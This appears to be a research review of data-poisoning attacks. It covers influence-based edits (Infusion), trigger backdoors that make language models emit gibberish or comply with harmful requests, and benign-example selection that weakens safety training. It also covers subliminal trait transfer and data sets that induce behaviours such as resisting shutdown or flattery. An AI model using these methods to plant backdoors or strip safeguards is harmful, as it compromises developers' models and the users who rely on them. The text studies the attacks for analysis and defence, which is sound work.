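For a model with 8 million parameters, $H$ would have 64 trillion entries, so Rosser and colleagues use an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats each layer separately and replaces that layer's part of $H$ with a combination of much smaller matrices.

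### Photographs

For the image experiments, Rosser and colleagues took a classifier trained for nine passes over 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. They edited 100 of the images (0.22%) and trained the classifier for a tenth pass on the edited set.

They ran this attack 2,000 times, pairing each test picture with all ten classes. The probability of the target class rose every time, by 23 percentage points on average. Before the attack, the target class was the classifier's top prediction in 10% of the runs, because one of the ten classes paired with each picture was always the one the classifier already predicted. After the attack, it was the top prediction in 37%. (The February and March 2026 versions of the paper give the same figures.) In the 1,800 runs where the target class was not already the top prediction, the attack changed the top prediction 547 times, or 30%.

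The average log-odds of the target class rose by 5.1, which multiplies the odds by about 170. This would raise a class's probability from 0.1% to about 15%. That is a large effect for 100 edited images, even though it often does not change the prediction.

Random noise had almost no effect when used in place of the calculated edits, so the gradient does matter here. Inserting a few copies of the test picture with the target label worked better than Infusion, but anyone who looked at those copies would see that they were mislabeled.

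Infusion also has a weakness on images that is unrelated to tokens. The attack generally became less effective when Rosser and colleagues retrained the classifier for more than one pass through the data, up to the full ten. The attack's estimates describe small changes around a model that has nearly finished training, and they become less reliable as retraining gets longer.

### Ciphers

A Caesar cipher replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Rosser and colleagues trained a small transformer to apply such ciphers, then tried to make it use the wrong shift. They edited 100 of 30,000 training examples. (They give the share as 0.03%, but it is 0.33%.)

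They edited the embeddings of these examples directly and trained on the edited vectors. A real attacker couldn't do this by supplying text, but the experiment is a useful test because it gave the attack nearly the same freedom as an attack on pixels. Even so, the attack could usually make the wrong answer only somewhat more probable. When a model gave the right answer a high probability, its predictions barely changed, and larger edits made its output incoherent.

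The model's confidence may matter because it affects how much a small edit changes the training update. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives the right one probability $p$. The example's training gradient is proportional to $1-p$, and a small change in the model's score for the answer changes that factor by an amount proportional to $p(1-p)$. This product is 0.25 when the model is undecided and 0.001 when $p$ is 99.9%, so the same small edit changes the training update about 250 times less when the model is nearly certain.

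The attack did better where the model's own way of calculating left an opening. Transformers trained on this kind of arithmetic often arrange the letters in a circle and score each possible answer with waves of several frequencies. If an answer comes from a shift that is wrong by $d$ places, the wave with frequency $k$ contributes an amount proportional to

$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k d}{N}\Big),$$

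where $N$ is the number of letters in the alphabet. The right answer has $d = 0$ and gets the full value of 1 from every wave. With 26 letters and $k = 13$, a wrong answer also gets 1 whenever $d$ is even, so this wave can't tell those answers apart. Since 29 is a prime number, an alphabet of 29 letters has no such wave.

The results fit this pattern. In the 26-letter alphabet, the attack worked better when the two shifts differed by an even number, and it was generally weaker in a 29-letter alphabet. Rosser and colleagues conclude that Infusion is best at amplifying patterns the model has already learned.

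### Children's stories

The language model had about 8 million parameters and had learned from TinyStories, a collection of 2.12 million short synthetic stories. The attacker wants it to predict one animal where another is correct, such as "cat" in place of "bee". The measurement adds up the difference between the two words' log-probabilities at every place in a set of held-out stories where the next word is "bee":

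$$f(\theta) = \sum_{t:\; y_t = \text{bee}} \Big[\log p_\theta(\text{cat} \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(\text{bee} \mid x_{<t})\Big].$$

Rosser and colleagues tried every ordered pairing of ten animals, 90 of which involved two different animals. For each pairing, they edited 100 stories and reran the last 1,000 training steps.

Infusion computes its edits with Geisler and colleagues' method, which keeps a set of token weights at each position. Every position starts with all its weight on the original token. Unlike the original method, Infusion converts the weights to tokens only at the end, after 30 rounds, by picking the token with the most weight at each position. This changed about 19 tokens in each story, or a tenth of the text. At those positions, a partial shift in weight became a complete change of token. At the other positions, the original token still had the most weight, so any smaller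 shift the optimiser had made was lost.

The measurement improved in most of the 90 experiments, by 42 on average, with a standard deviation of 40. This is a total over many places in the text, so the effect at each place was small. For example, if the held-out stories used the word "bee" 1,000 times, the odds of "cat" against "bee" would have risen by only about 4% at each place. The effect was specific to the chosen animal, whose probability rose more than that of the eight other animals, by a margin too consistent to be chance.

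However, the chosen animal overtook the correct one at only about 0.1% of the places. Overtaking the correct animal is a less strict criterion than the one in the image experiments, where the target class had to beat all nine others.

| | Photographs | Ciphers | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker optimises | Pixels | Embeddings | Token weights |
| Conversion to real tokens | Not needed | None | Once, at the end |
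| Examples edited | 100 of 45,000 | 100 of 30,000 | 100 of 64,000 in the repeated steps |
| What should change | The label of one picture | The shift the model applies | One animal word, in every story |
| Result | Top prediction changed in 30% of runs where it could | Small shifts in probability, few changed answers | Small shifts in probability, changed ranking at 0.1% of places |

In one published example, the goal was to replace "bee" with "cat", but the edits to a story about a birdcage removed several mentions of the cat and inserted "bee" and "hive". As ordinary training text, the edited story gives the model more examples of "bee" to predict.

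This may be a side effect of how language models learn. An image attacker changes the picture and leaves its label alone, but each token in a story is both context for later tokens and a token the model learns to predict. A token that helps the attacker as context can hurt the attack when the model learns to predict it. Rosser and colleagues don't test whether this happened.

The example also suggests that a lack of suitable words wasn't the problem. A story about a cat that lives in a hive and makes honey would probably have taught the model more of what the attacker wanted. The vocabulary has all the tokens for such a story, but the method didn't find them.

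### Which explanations survive the cipher test?

Rosser and colleagues give four reasons why Infusion worked less well on the language model. The model was larger, the 100 edited documents were a smaller share of the training data, the influence estimates were less accurate, and the edits had to become real tokens.

In the cipher experiment, the attack rarely changed an answer, even though the model was small, a larger share of the data was edited than in the photograph experiment, and the edits were never converted to tokens. Either inaccurate influence estimates were enough to weaken the attack, or another factor weakened it. The model's confidence is an obvious candidate.

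Discreteness could still be a major problem in the story experiment. A letter in a Caesar cipher has only one correct encryption, so a well-trained model can be almost certain of it. A story can continue in many ways, so the story model should usually be less certain and easier to influence. If confidence was less of an obstacle there, the other causes, including discreteness, must account for more of the weak result.

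Model size is probably the least important of the four reasons. The story model had about 8 million parameters, comparable to the about 11 million in the standard 18-layer image network that Geiping and colleagues poisoned successfully.

The share of poisoned data is harder to judge because it depends on which stories are counted. The edited stories made up 0.16% of the 64,000 in the repeated training steps, not much less than the 0.22% for photographs. But they made up only 0.005% of the full collection, which the model had read about nine times. The story model also repeated only about one training step in 300 on edited data, compared with one in ten for the image classifier, so it had much less time to learn from the edits. However, an edit near the end of training may also have less time to fade.

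Several papers document inaccurate influence estimates. *Delta-Influence*, which proposes a better way to trace poisoned examples, reports that EK-FAC often fails to connect a model's abnormal behaviour to the poison that caused it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* cites several recent studies of large language models in which influence estimates only weakly matched the real effects of removing or reweighting data.

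It is less clear that these errors explain the difference between images and text. Rubinstein and Hopkins, in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, found that the estimates are often imprecise, and usually too low, when a model has about as many parameters as training examples or more, even with logistic regression. The image classifier had only 45,000 training examples, so its estimates should have the same problem. The poor estimates that Ilyas and Engstrom measured also came from CIFAR-10 images. Infusion succeeded on images despite such errors, perhaps because an edit can help even if the attacker badly misjudges the size of its effect.

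The goals also differed, which may matter as much as anything else on the list. For photographs, all 100 edits had to change the prediction on a single picture, while for stories they had to change the model's preference wherever a certain word came next. The second goal is probably much harder even when the data stays the same, since the token search of Wallace and colleagues did far better against single known reviews than against unseen sentences about a film whose name it couldn't use.

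The study can't show how much each cause contributed, because nearly all of them changed at once between the photographs and the stories. The results also measure different things, 30% of pictures and 0.1% of word positions, so the gap between them can't be divided into shares for causes such as tokens and poor estimates.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would keep everything about the story experiment the same except the final conversion to tokens. The researcher would take the same model, the same 100 stories and the same measurement, and compare three numbers:

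1. The improvement in $f$ that the influence estimate predicts for the optimised token weights.
2. The improvement after actually training on those weights, with the model reading a mixture of tokens at each position.
3. The improvement after training on the tokens that Infusion picks at the end.

If training on the mixtures had much less effect than predicted, the problem would be the influence estimate. If the mixtures worked well but the final tokens didn't, the problem would be the conversion to tokens. If both training runs gave equally weak results, discreteness would have done little to weaken this attack, and something else would have to explain the results.

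The experiment would need little extra computation. Rosser and colleagues already repeated 1,000 training steps for every pair of animals, and training on the mixtures would take one more run of the same length. The researcher would have to decide what the model should learn to predict at a position that holds a mixture. *Winter Soldier* uses the mixture as the target during optimisation, so the model learns to predict each token in proportion to its weight. The same choice would work here.

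Two more runs would help. One would use unrestricted vectors, as in the cipher experiment, because mixtures are more constrained than pixels. The other would search over real tokens from the start and test each candidate. Without this second run, a large loss at the end might only mean that converting everything at once missed better tokens.

The closest comparison for training data is a text distillation experiment by Maekawa and colleagues, in which optimised vectors trained BERT well but stopped doing so once they were converted to tokens. Generating real text throughout avoided part of that loss. With five examples per class, BERT still scored lower when trained on the generated text than on the original vectors, by 17 points on film reviews, 23 on judging whether two questions mean the same, and 36 on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

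Those gaps probably overstate the effect of discreteness, because only the vectors had optimised labels and learning rates. But they do show that the effect depends on the task. An ordinary film review is a good example of sentiment, but no single pair of sentences shows as clearly what it means for one statement to follow from another.

*Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training* (Pakdamansavoji, Rezaei et al., 2026) explains why a few texts can be enough. When a model learns to answer with a single word for each class, all the examples in a class push its parameters in similar directions. The combined gradient of a large data set then lies along a few directions, which a handful of synthetic texts can match closely. A poisoner with an equally simple goal might lose little by having to use real words, but one who needs an unusual combination of parameter changes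 has fewer suitable texts to choose from.

### Free vectors and real tokens in prompts

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from ETH Zürich, makes nearly the comparison needed here, but for prompts rather than training data. Akar looked for a 20-token suffix that makes a chat model answer English questions in German. The suffix had to imitate a *steering vector*, a direction in the model's internal activations that researchers can add while the model runs to change its behaviour. Akar computed this vector from the difference between activations on German and English text, then searched for suffixes that would bring the activations close to where the vector would have moved them.

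One version of the search used GCG, the token-flip method, to choose 20 real tokens. The other replaced them with free vectors and optimised those by ordinary gradient descent. Both versions used the same model, the same 30 test questions and the same target activations. The table shows the share of questions the model answered in German, for two strengths of the steering vector.

| Model | Strength | Free vectors | Real tokens |
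|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 | 97% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 93% | 87% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 | 93% | 80% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2 | 70% | 97% |

At the lower strength, free vectors did better than the token search on both models. The difference is 13 questions out of 30 on Gemma, which is too many to put down to chance, but only four on Qwen, which could easily be chance. Part of the Gemma gap may come from numerical precision, because the token search succeeded 70% of the time when Akar ran the model at higher precision. Akar notes that this improvement is no larger than the variation between random seeds.

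At the higher strength, the gap almost disappeared on Gemma, and real tokens worked better than free vectors on Qwen. With free vectors, Qwen often gave no answer at all. Akar suggests that the vectors had pushed the activations to extreme values from which the model couldn't produce text. Free vectors came closer to the target activations than any real suffix did, so discreteness did limit how closely the search could match its target. But a closer match didn't always produce more German answers, and the restriction to real tokens may even have protected Qwen from a target that was too extreme.

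Akar also tried replacing each optimised vector with the nearest token, but the resulting suffixes produced no German answers. On Gemma at the lower strength, the results were 97% for free vectors, 53% for real tokens found by a search, and zero for free vectors converted at the end. A better search for tokens therefore recovers more than half of the drop, all of which would have seemed due to discreteness if the experiment had included only the free and converted vectors. Infusion's story experiment also used a conversion at the end, so its weak result may be due as much to that choice as to text.

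The objective mattered about as much as the restriction to tokens. Akar ran the same token search with GCG's usual objective, which is to make the model begin its answer with a fixed German sentence. On Gemma, this succeeded for 37% of the questions, compared with 87% when the objective was to imitate the steering vector at the higher strength. That is a difference of 50 points, while the largest gap between free vectors and real tokens was 43 points. Akar tried only one German sentence, and another might have done better.

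These results concern prompts, but a poison has to affect the model through training. Akar's token search could test about 128,000 candidates for each question. Testing that many candidates for a poison example would mean simulating at least 128,000 training steps.

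## Do people who poison text need gradients at all?

People who poison text don't need gradients for most purposes. A poisoner who is willing to let the trigger phrase appear in the poisoned text can write the poison by hand, find suitable sentences in existing text, or have a language model write them. The text is already made of real tokens, so the poisoner doesn't have to round anything to tokens. Some of these methods still use gradients, but mostly to choose or score whole texts rather than to change individual words.

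### Writing the poison openly

The simplest poison is an example of the behaviour the attacker wants. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, from scratch on data containing such poisons. Each poison document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and a run of random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger.

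The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poison documents, but not with 100. Souly and colleagues counted it as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's own writing by more than 50, and by the end of training the increases exceeded 200. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but needed no more poison. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

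In Wan and colleagues' simple classifier, clean text without the trigger couldn't dilute the poison at all, though it should have some effect in a neural network. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean text alone, and the attack's success rate slowly fell.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data during fine-tuning, when developers further train a model on examples of good answers. Souly and colleagues tried to make Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

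These poisons all contain the trigger, so a victim can search for them and delete them, but only after discovering the trigger. An attacker who accepts the risk of discovery doesn't need a gradient-guided search. However, Souly and colleagues didn't test whether behaviour planted in the first stage of training would survive the safety training that developers apply afterwards.

### Choosing from existing text

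Wan and colleagues needed neither a gradient nor new sentences. They took existing labelled texts, replaced names in them with the trigger phrase, and gave each text $x$ a score:

$$\phi(x) = \mathrm{Norm}\big(\mathrm{count}(x)\big) - \mathrm{Norm}\big(p(\text{positive} \mid x)\big).$$

The first term counts how often the trigger appears, and the second is the probability a language model gives the label "positive". $\mathrm{Norm}$ rescales each term to between 0 and 1. Both terms come from the gradient of the simple classifier, but computing the score takes only a count and one run of the language model.

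The method also works with correct labels. The highest-scoring texts that really are positive tend to be only mildly positive, and Wan and colleagues removed any mislabeled texts by hand. On tasks it hadn't trained on, the model misclassified 55.6% of negative texts that mentioned the trigger with 100 of these clean-label poisons, and 77.6% with 400. With 100 falsely labeled poisons, it misclassified 92.8%.

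Even the value of scoring is uncertain. In a comparison using 100 falsely labelled poisons, randomly chosen texts caused more errors on sentiment tasks than high-scoring ones, 83.8% against 69.2%. On tasks such as detecting toxic comments, random texts caused far fewer errors, 37.7% against 70.7%. High-scoring texts are also easier to detect, because the model gets them wrong. When Wan and colleagues deleted the 6.3% of training examples with the highest loss, they removed half of the falsely labelled poisons, and the attack's success fell to 35.2%.

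An attacker can also select text whose effect isn't visible in any single example. In 2024, Luxi He and colleagues looked for harmless examples that would weaken a chat model's safety training. They chose 100 whose gradients pointed in the same direction as those of harmful examples and away from those of safe ones. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), fine-tuning on them raised the success rate of harmful requests to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. The method resembles gradient matching, except that the attacker selects examples without editing them.

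Gradients aren't essential even for choosing harmless examples that weaken a model's safety. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) notes that He and colleagues also selected examples by the similarity of the model's internal representations. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) picks out unusual examples instead of comparing them with harmful ones. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) fine-tuned models on the 100 harmless examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. More than 52% of harmful requests then succeeded, and random examples did even more damage. The choice of examples changed how much safety the models lost, but fine-tuning on harmless text was enough to cause a large loss.

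*Logit-linear selection* works for a wider range of traits and uses no gradients at all. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, developed it mainly for preference data, where each example pairs a better answer with a worse one. The version for ordinary questions and answers is easier to write down. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$, the score is

$$\log p(y \mid s, x) - \log p(y \mid x),$$

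where $s$ is an instruction telling a model to have the desired trait, such as a tendency to flatter. The score measures how much more likely the answer becomes when the model has that instruction, and the method keeps the highest-scoring examples.

In one test, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used the method to select 25,000 of 740,000 preference pairs. Compared with models trained on random pairs, models trained on the selected pairs became more flattering, or more malicious when the instruction asked for that.

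The selected pairs can look unrelated to the trait because each needs to favour it only slightly. If the pairs differ independently, the trait's contribution to the training signal grows in proportion to the number of pairs $n$, while the random variation grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. If the tendency in each pair is one-fiftieth the size of that pair's random variation, the total tendency across 25,000 pairs is about three times the total random variation. A poisoner who can supply only 50 examples benefits much less from this averaging.

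### Having a language model rewrite the text

Language models can also write the poisons. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* introduced a method for this, AutoPoison, in 2023. More recent experiments compare rewritten text with gradient-based alternatives.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* uses influence functions to decide which examples to change, but not how to change them. The researchers wanted models to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They ranked the fine-tuning examples by their estimated influence on this behaviour and selected 2.5% from one end of the ranking. They kept the questions in these examples and replaced each answer with a ready-made statement that the question couldn't be answered.

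The largest of four models, with 7 billion parameters, declined 47% of unanswerable questions before any examples were rewritten. Rewriting examples from the bottom of the ranking raised this share to 63%, and rewriting examples from the top raised it to 60%. Rewriting random examples raised it only to 50%. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight, while keeping the original answers, had small and inconsistent effects.

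Influence functions therefore identified useful examples to change, even though they poorly predicted the effects of deleting or reweighting those examples. Infusion also used them to choose its examples, but its small edits to children's stories had little effect. The two experiments had different goals and models, so comparing them doesn't prove that the small edits caused Infusion's weak results. Still, the experiments show that influence estimates can be good enough to choose examples for a language model if the new text openly demonstrates the desired behaviour.

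Choosing the examples well isn't always necessary. In a second test, the researchers replaced answers with ones that weakened the 7-billion-parameter model's refusals. The model's score on one safety benchmark fell from 84% to 63% with random examples and to 42% with top-ranked ones. On another, it fell from 79% to about 35% with random examples and 33% with top-ranked ones.

### Gradient edits and instructed rewriting on the same task

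*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* compares the two approaches directly. In both, the owner of a "teacher" model alters the model's written reasoning to harm any "student" model that a rival trains on it, but must keep the final answer correct. The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter teacher, three smaller students and two sets of mathematics problems.

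The owner doesn't know which student the rival will train, so the gradient methods use a stand-in. The researchers tried several versions:

- The main version uses the second-order gradient to move the embeddings of the reasoning in small steps that raise the student's test loss. After ten rounds, it replaces each vector with the nearest token.
- A cheaper version raises the stand-in's loss on the reasoning itself, in the hope that text the model finds hard to predict is also hard to learn from. It needs no simulated training step.
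- A third version adds random noise to the stand-in's parameters, so that the edits depend less on one particular model.
- The token-flip version changes 30 tokens, relying on the estimates alone without testing any flip.

The other approach uses a language model with 120 billion parameters to rewrite the reasoning. In one version, the researchers ask the model to make the reasoning unhelpful for training. In a second version, a language model proposes instructions for the rewrite, and the researchers keep those that do the most damage in trial runs. The most effective instruction was to use dense, formal and highly technical language.

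Both kinds of rewriting reduced what the students learned substantially more than the embedding edits did. Token flips had a limited effect. The table gives the students' accuracy after training on the original reasoning and on reasoning rewritten with the best instruction.

| Student | School problems, original | School problems, rewritten | Competition problems, original | Competition problems, rewritten |
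|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1% | 5.9% | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7% | 8.6% | 15.4% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9% | 13.6% | 44.2% | 13.7% |

The rewritten reasoning was still readable. A language model judge rated its quality 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for the original. The researchers didn't publish the same measurements for the gradient versions, so it's unclear how much those edits reduced fluency.

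The comparison favours rewriting. The rewriter could change the whole text, while the token-flip version could change only 30 tokens and the embedding version changed just over 100 on average in the school problems. The researchers suggest that the token flips had a weak effect because there were so few of them. The rewriter was also far larger than the model that guided the gradient edits. With a 7-billion-parameter rewriter, the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B on school problems still fell by more than 27 points, to 30.2%, compared with 8.6% with the larger rewriter.

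The search for an instruction also had an advantage over a token search because it had only about 30 candidates to test, from five rounds of about six new instructions each. For each one, the researchers could train three small models on 100 rewritten examples and measure the damage. A token search has far too many candidates for that. Changing the instruction can alter every sentence of every example at once, and the result is normally still fluent.

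It isn't clear why the rewritten reasoning is so harmful. Difficult vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because students learned almost as much as usual when the teacher wrote in a similar style from the start. Making a student worse is an easy goal for a search, because many different texts will do it, so the experiment doesn't show that rewriting would beat gradients if the owner wanted one precise change in the student's behaviour.

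### Putting the poison in the picture

Some models process both images and text, so attackers can again adjust continuous values. *Shadowcast*, a 2024 attack by Yuancheng Xu and colleagues, altered only the pixels and left the captions accurate and natural. It changed photographs of one politician very slightly, so that the model's image layers produced nearly the same features for them as for photographs of another. After training on the altered photographs, the model called the second politician by the first one's name. As few as 50 poison examples could be enough to cause this.

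This is feature collision with a caption in place of the label. Developers of these models often keep the image layers fixed, which helps the attacker because the features then don't change during training. But the method changes how a model describes pictures, so an attacker who wants to change its response to a written phrase still has to work with text.

### Effects that no example shows

Optimised text seems most useful when the poison must stay hidden even from someone who knows what to look for, as with a no-overlap poison. But several recent methods produce hidden effects without optimising tokens.

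One method is to have a model with the desired trait write the data. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a biased model produce harmless-looking creative writing and code, then filtered the results. Other models fine-tuned on this text picked up targeted social biases and mostly kept their general abilities.

However, an attacker may need to know which model the victim will start from. In a related experiment by Anthropic, a model with a favourite animal wrote lists of numbers, and other models trained on the lists came to prefer the same animal. The preference didn't transfer reliably when the models had different starting points, which suggests that the numbers carried patterns specific to one model.

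Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) showed in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* that hidden effects are fairly easy to find. They looked for small sets of about 150 questions and answers that read like ordinary training data but change a model's behaviour elsewhere. One of their methods imitates evolution. A language model writes short descriptions of possible data sets, and another turns each description into examples. The method then trains a small model on those examples and measures the result. It keeps the best descriptions, makes small changes to them and repeats.

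With this and three other methods, Ye and colleagues produced 6,575 data sets for eight behaviours, such as acting distressed or resisting shutdown. In one set, the examples were everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model trained on them apologised repeatedly when criticised. When machine learning researchers read some of the data sets and chose a behaviour that each would cause, they were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the data sets (72%) also affected five other models, but the share fell to 53% for the data sets whose effects were hardest to predict.

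These results weaken the case that hidden effects require optimised tokens, but the effects are not very precise. An average data set in the human study caused about four of the eight behaviours, so guessing would have been right half the time. The target behaviour often remained fairly rare, and some data sets lost their effect when Ye and colleagues trained on them again. The eight behaviours are also broad tendencies, which a wide variety of ordinary text might encourage slightly. A link between a random prompt and a random response, as in *Winter Soldier*, is a much more specific target, and Ye and colleagues didn't test anything like it.

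Gradients are more valuable for such specific targets. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* used them to produce a set of rewritten Wikipedia articles that leave a QR code in GPT-2's weights after training. The code is a 21-by-21 grid of squares, each showing whether one weight rose or fell during training. The method could in principle work without gradients by training a model on each new set of articles and checking the pattern. But this would give only one score for the whole set, while the gradient gives each article its own score. The researchers also estimate that working without gradients could take thousands of times as much computation.

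That leaves few goals that call for optimising the tokens. The clearest is to plant an arbitrary association that never appears in the data, using only a few examples. A data owner might do this to prove that someone trained on their text. An owner who controls more of the data has easier options. In the trace-rewriting experiments, the owner had a language model insert a secret phrase and its completion openly into 10% of the reasoning texts. With 20 test questions, the owner detected at least 99% of the student models trained on those texts, with a false alarm rate of at most 2%.

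A developer who finds an open mark like this can delete it, so an owner who expects a careful search has more reason to hide it. The texts in *Winter Soldier* hide the secret, but they are garbled and easy to filter out. A language model writes every word of the articles behind the QR code, so they are not garbled. However, the owner needs the model's weights from before and after training to read that mark, and companies that sell access to a model usually keep those weights private.
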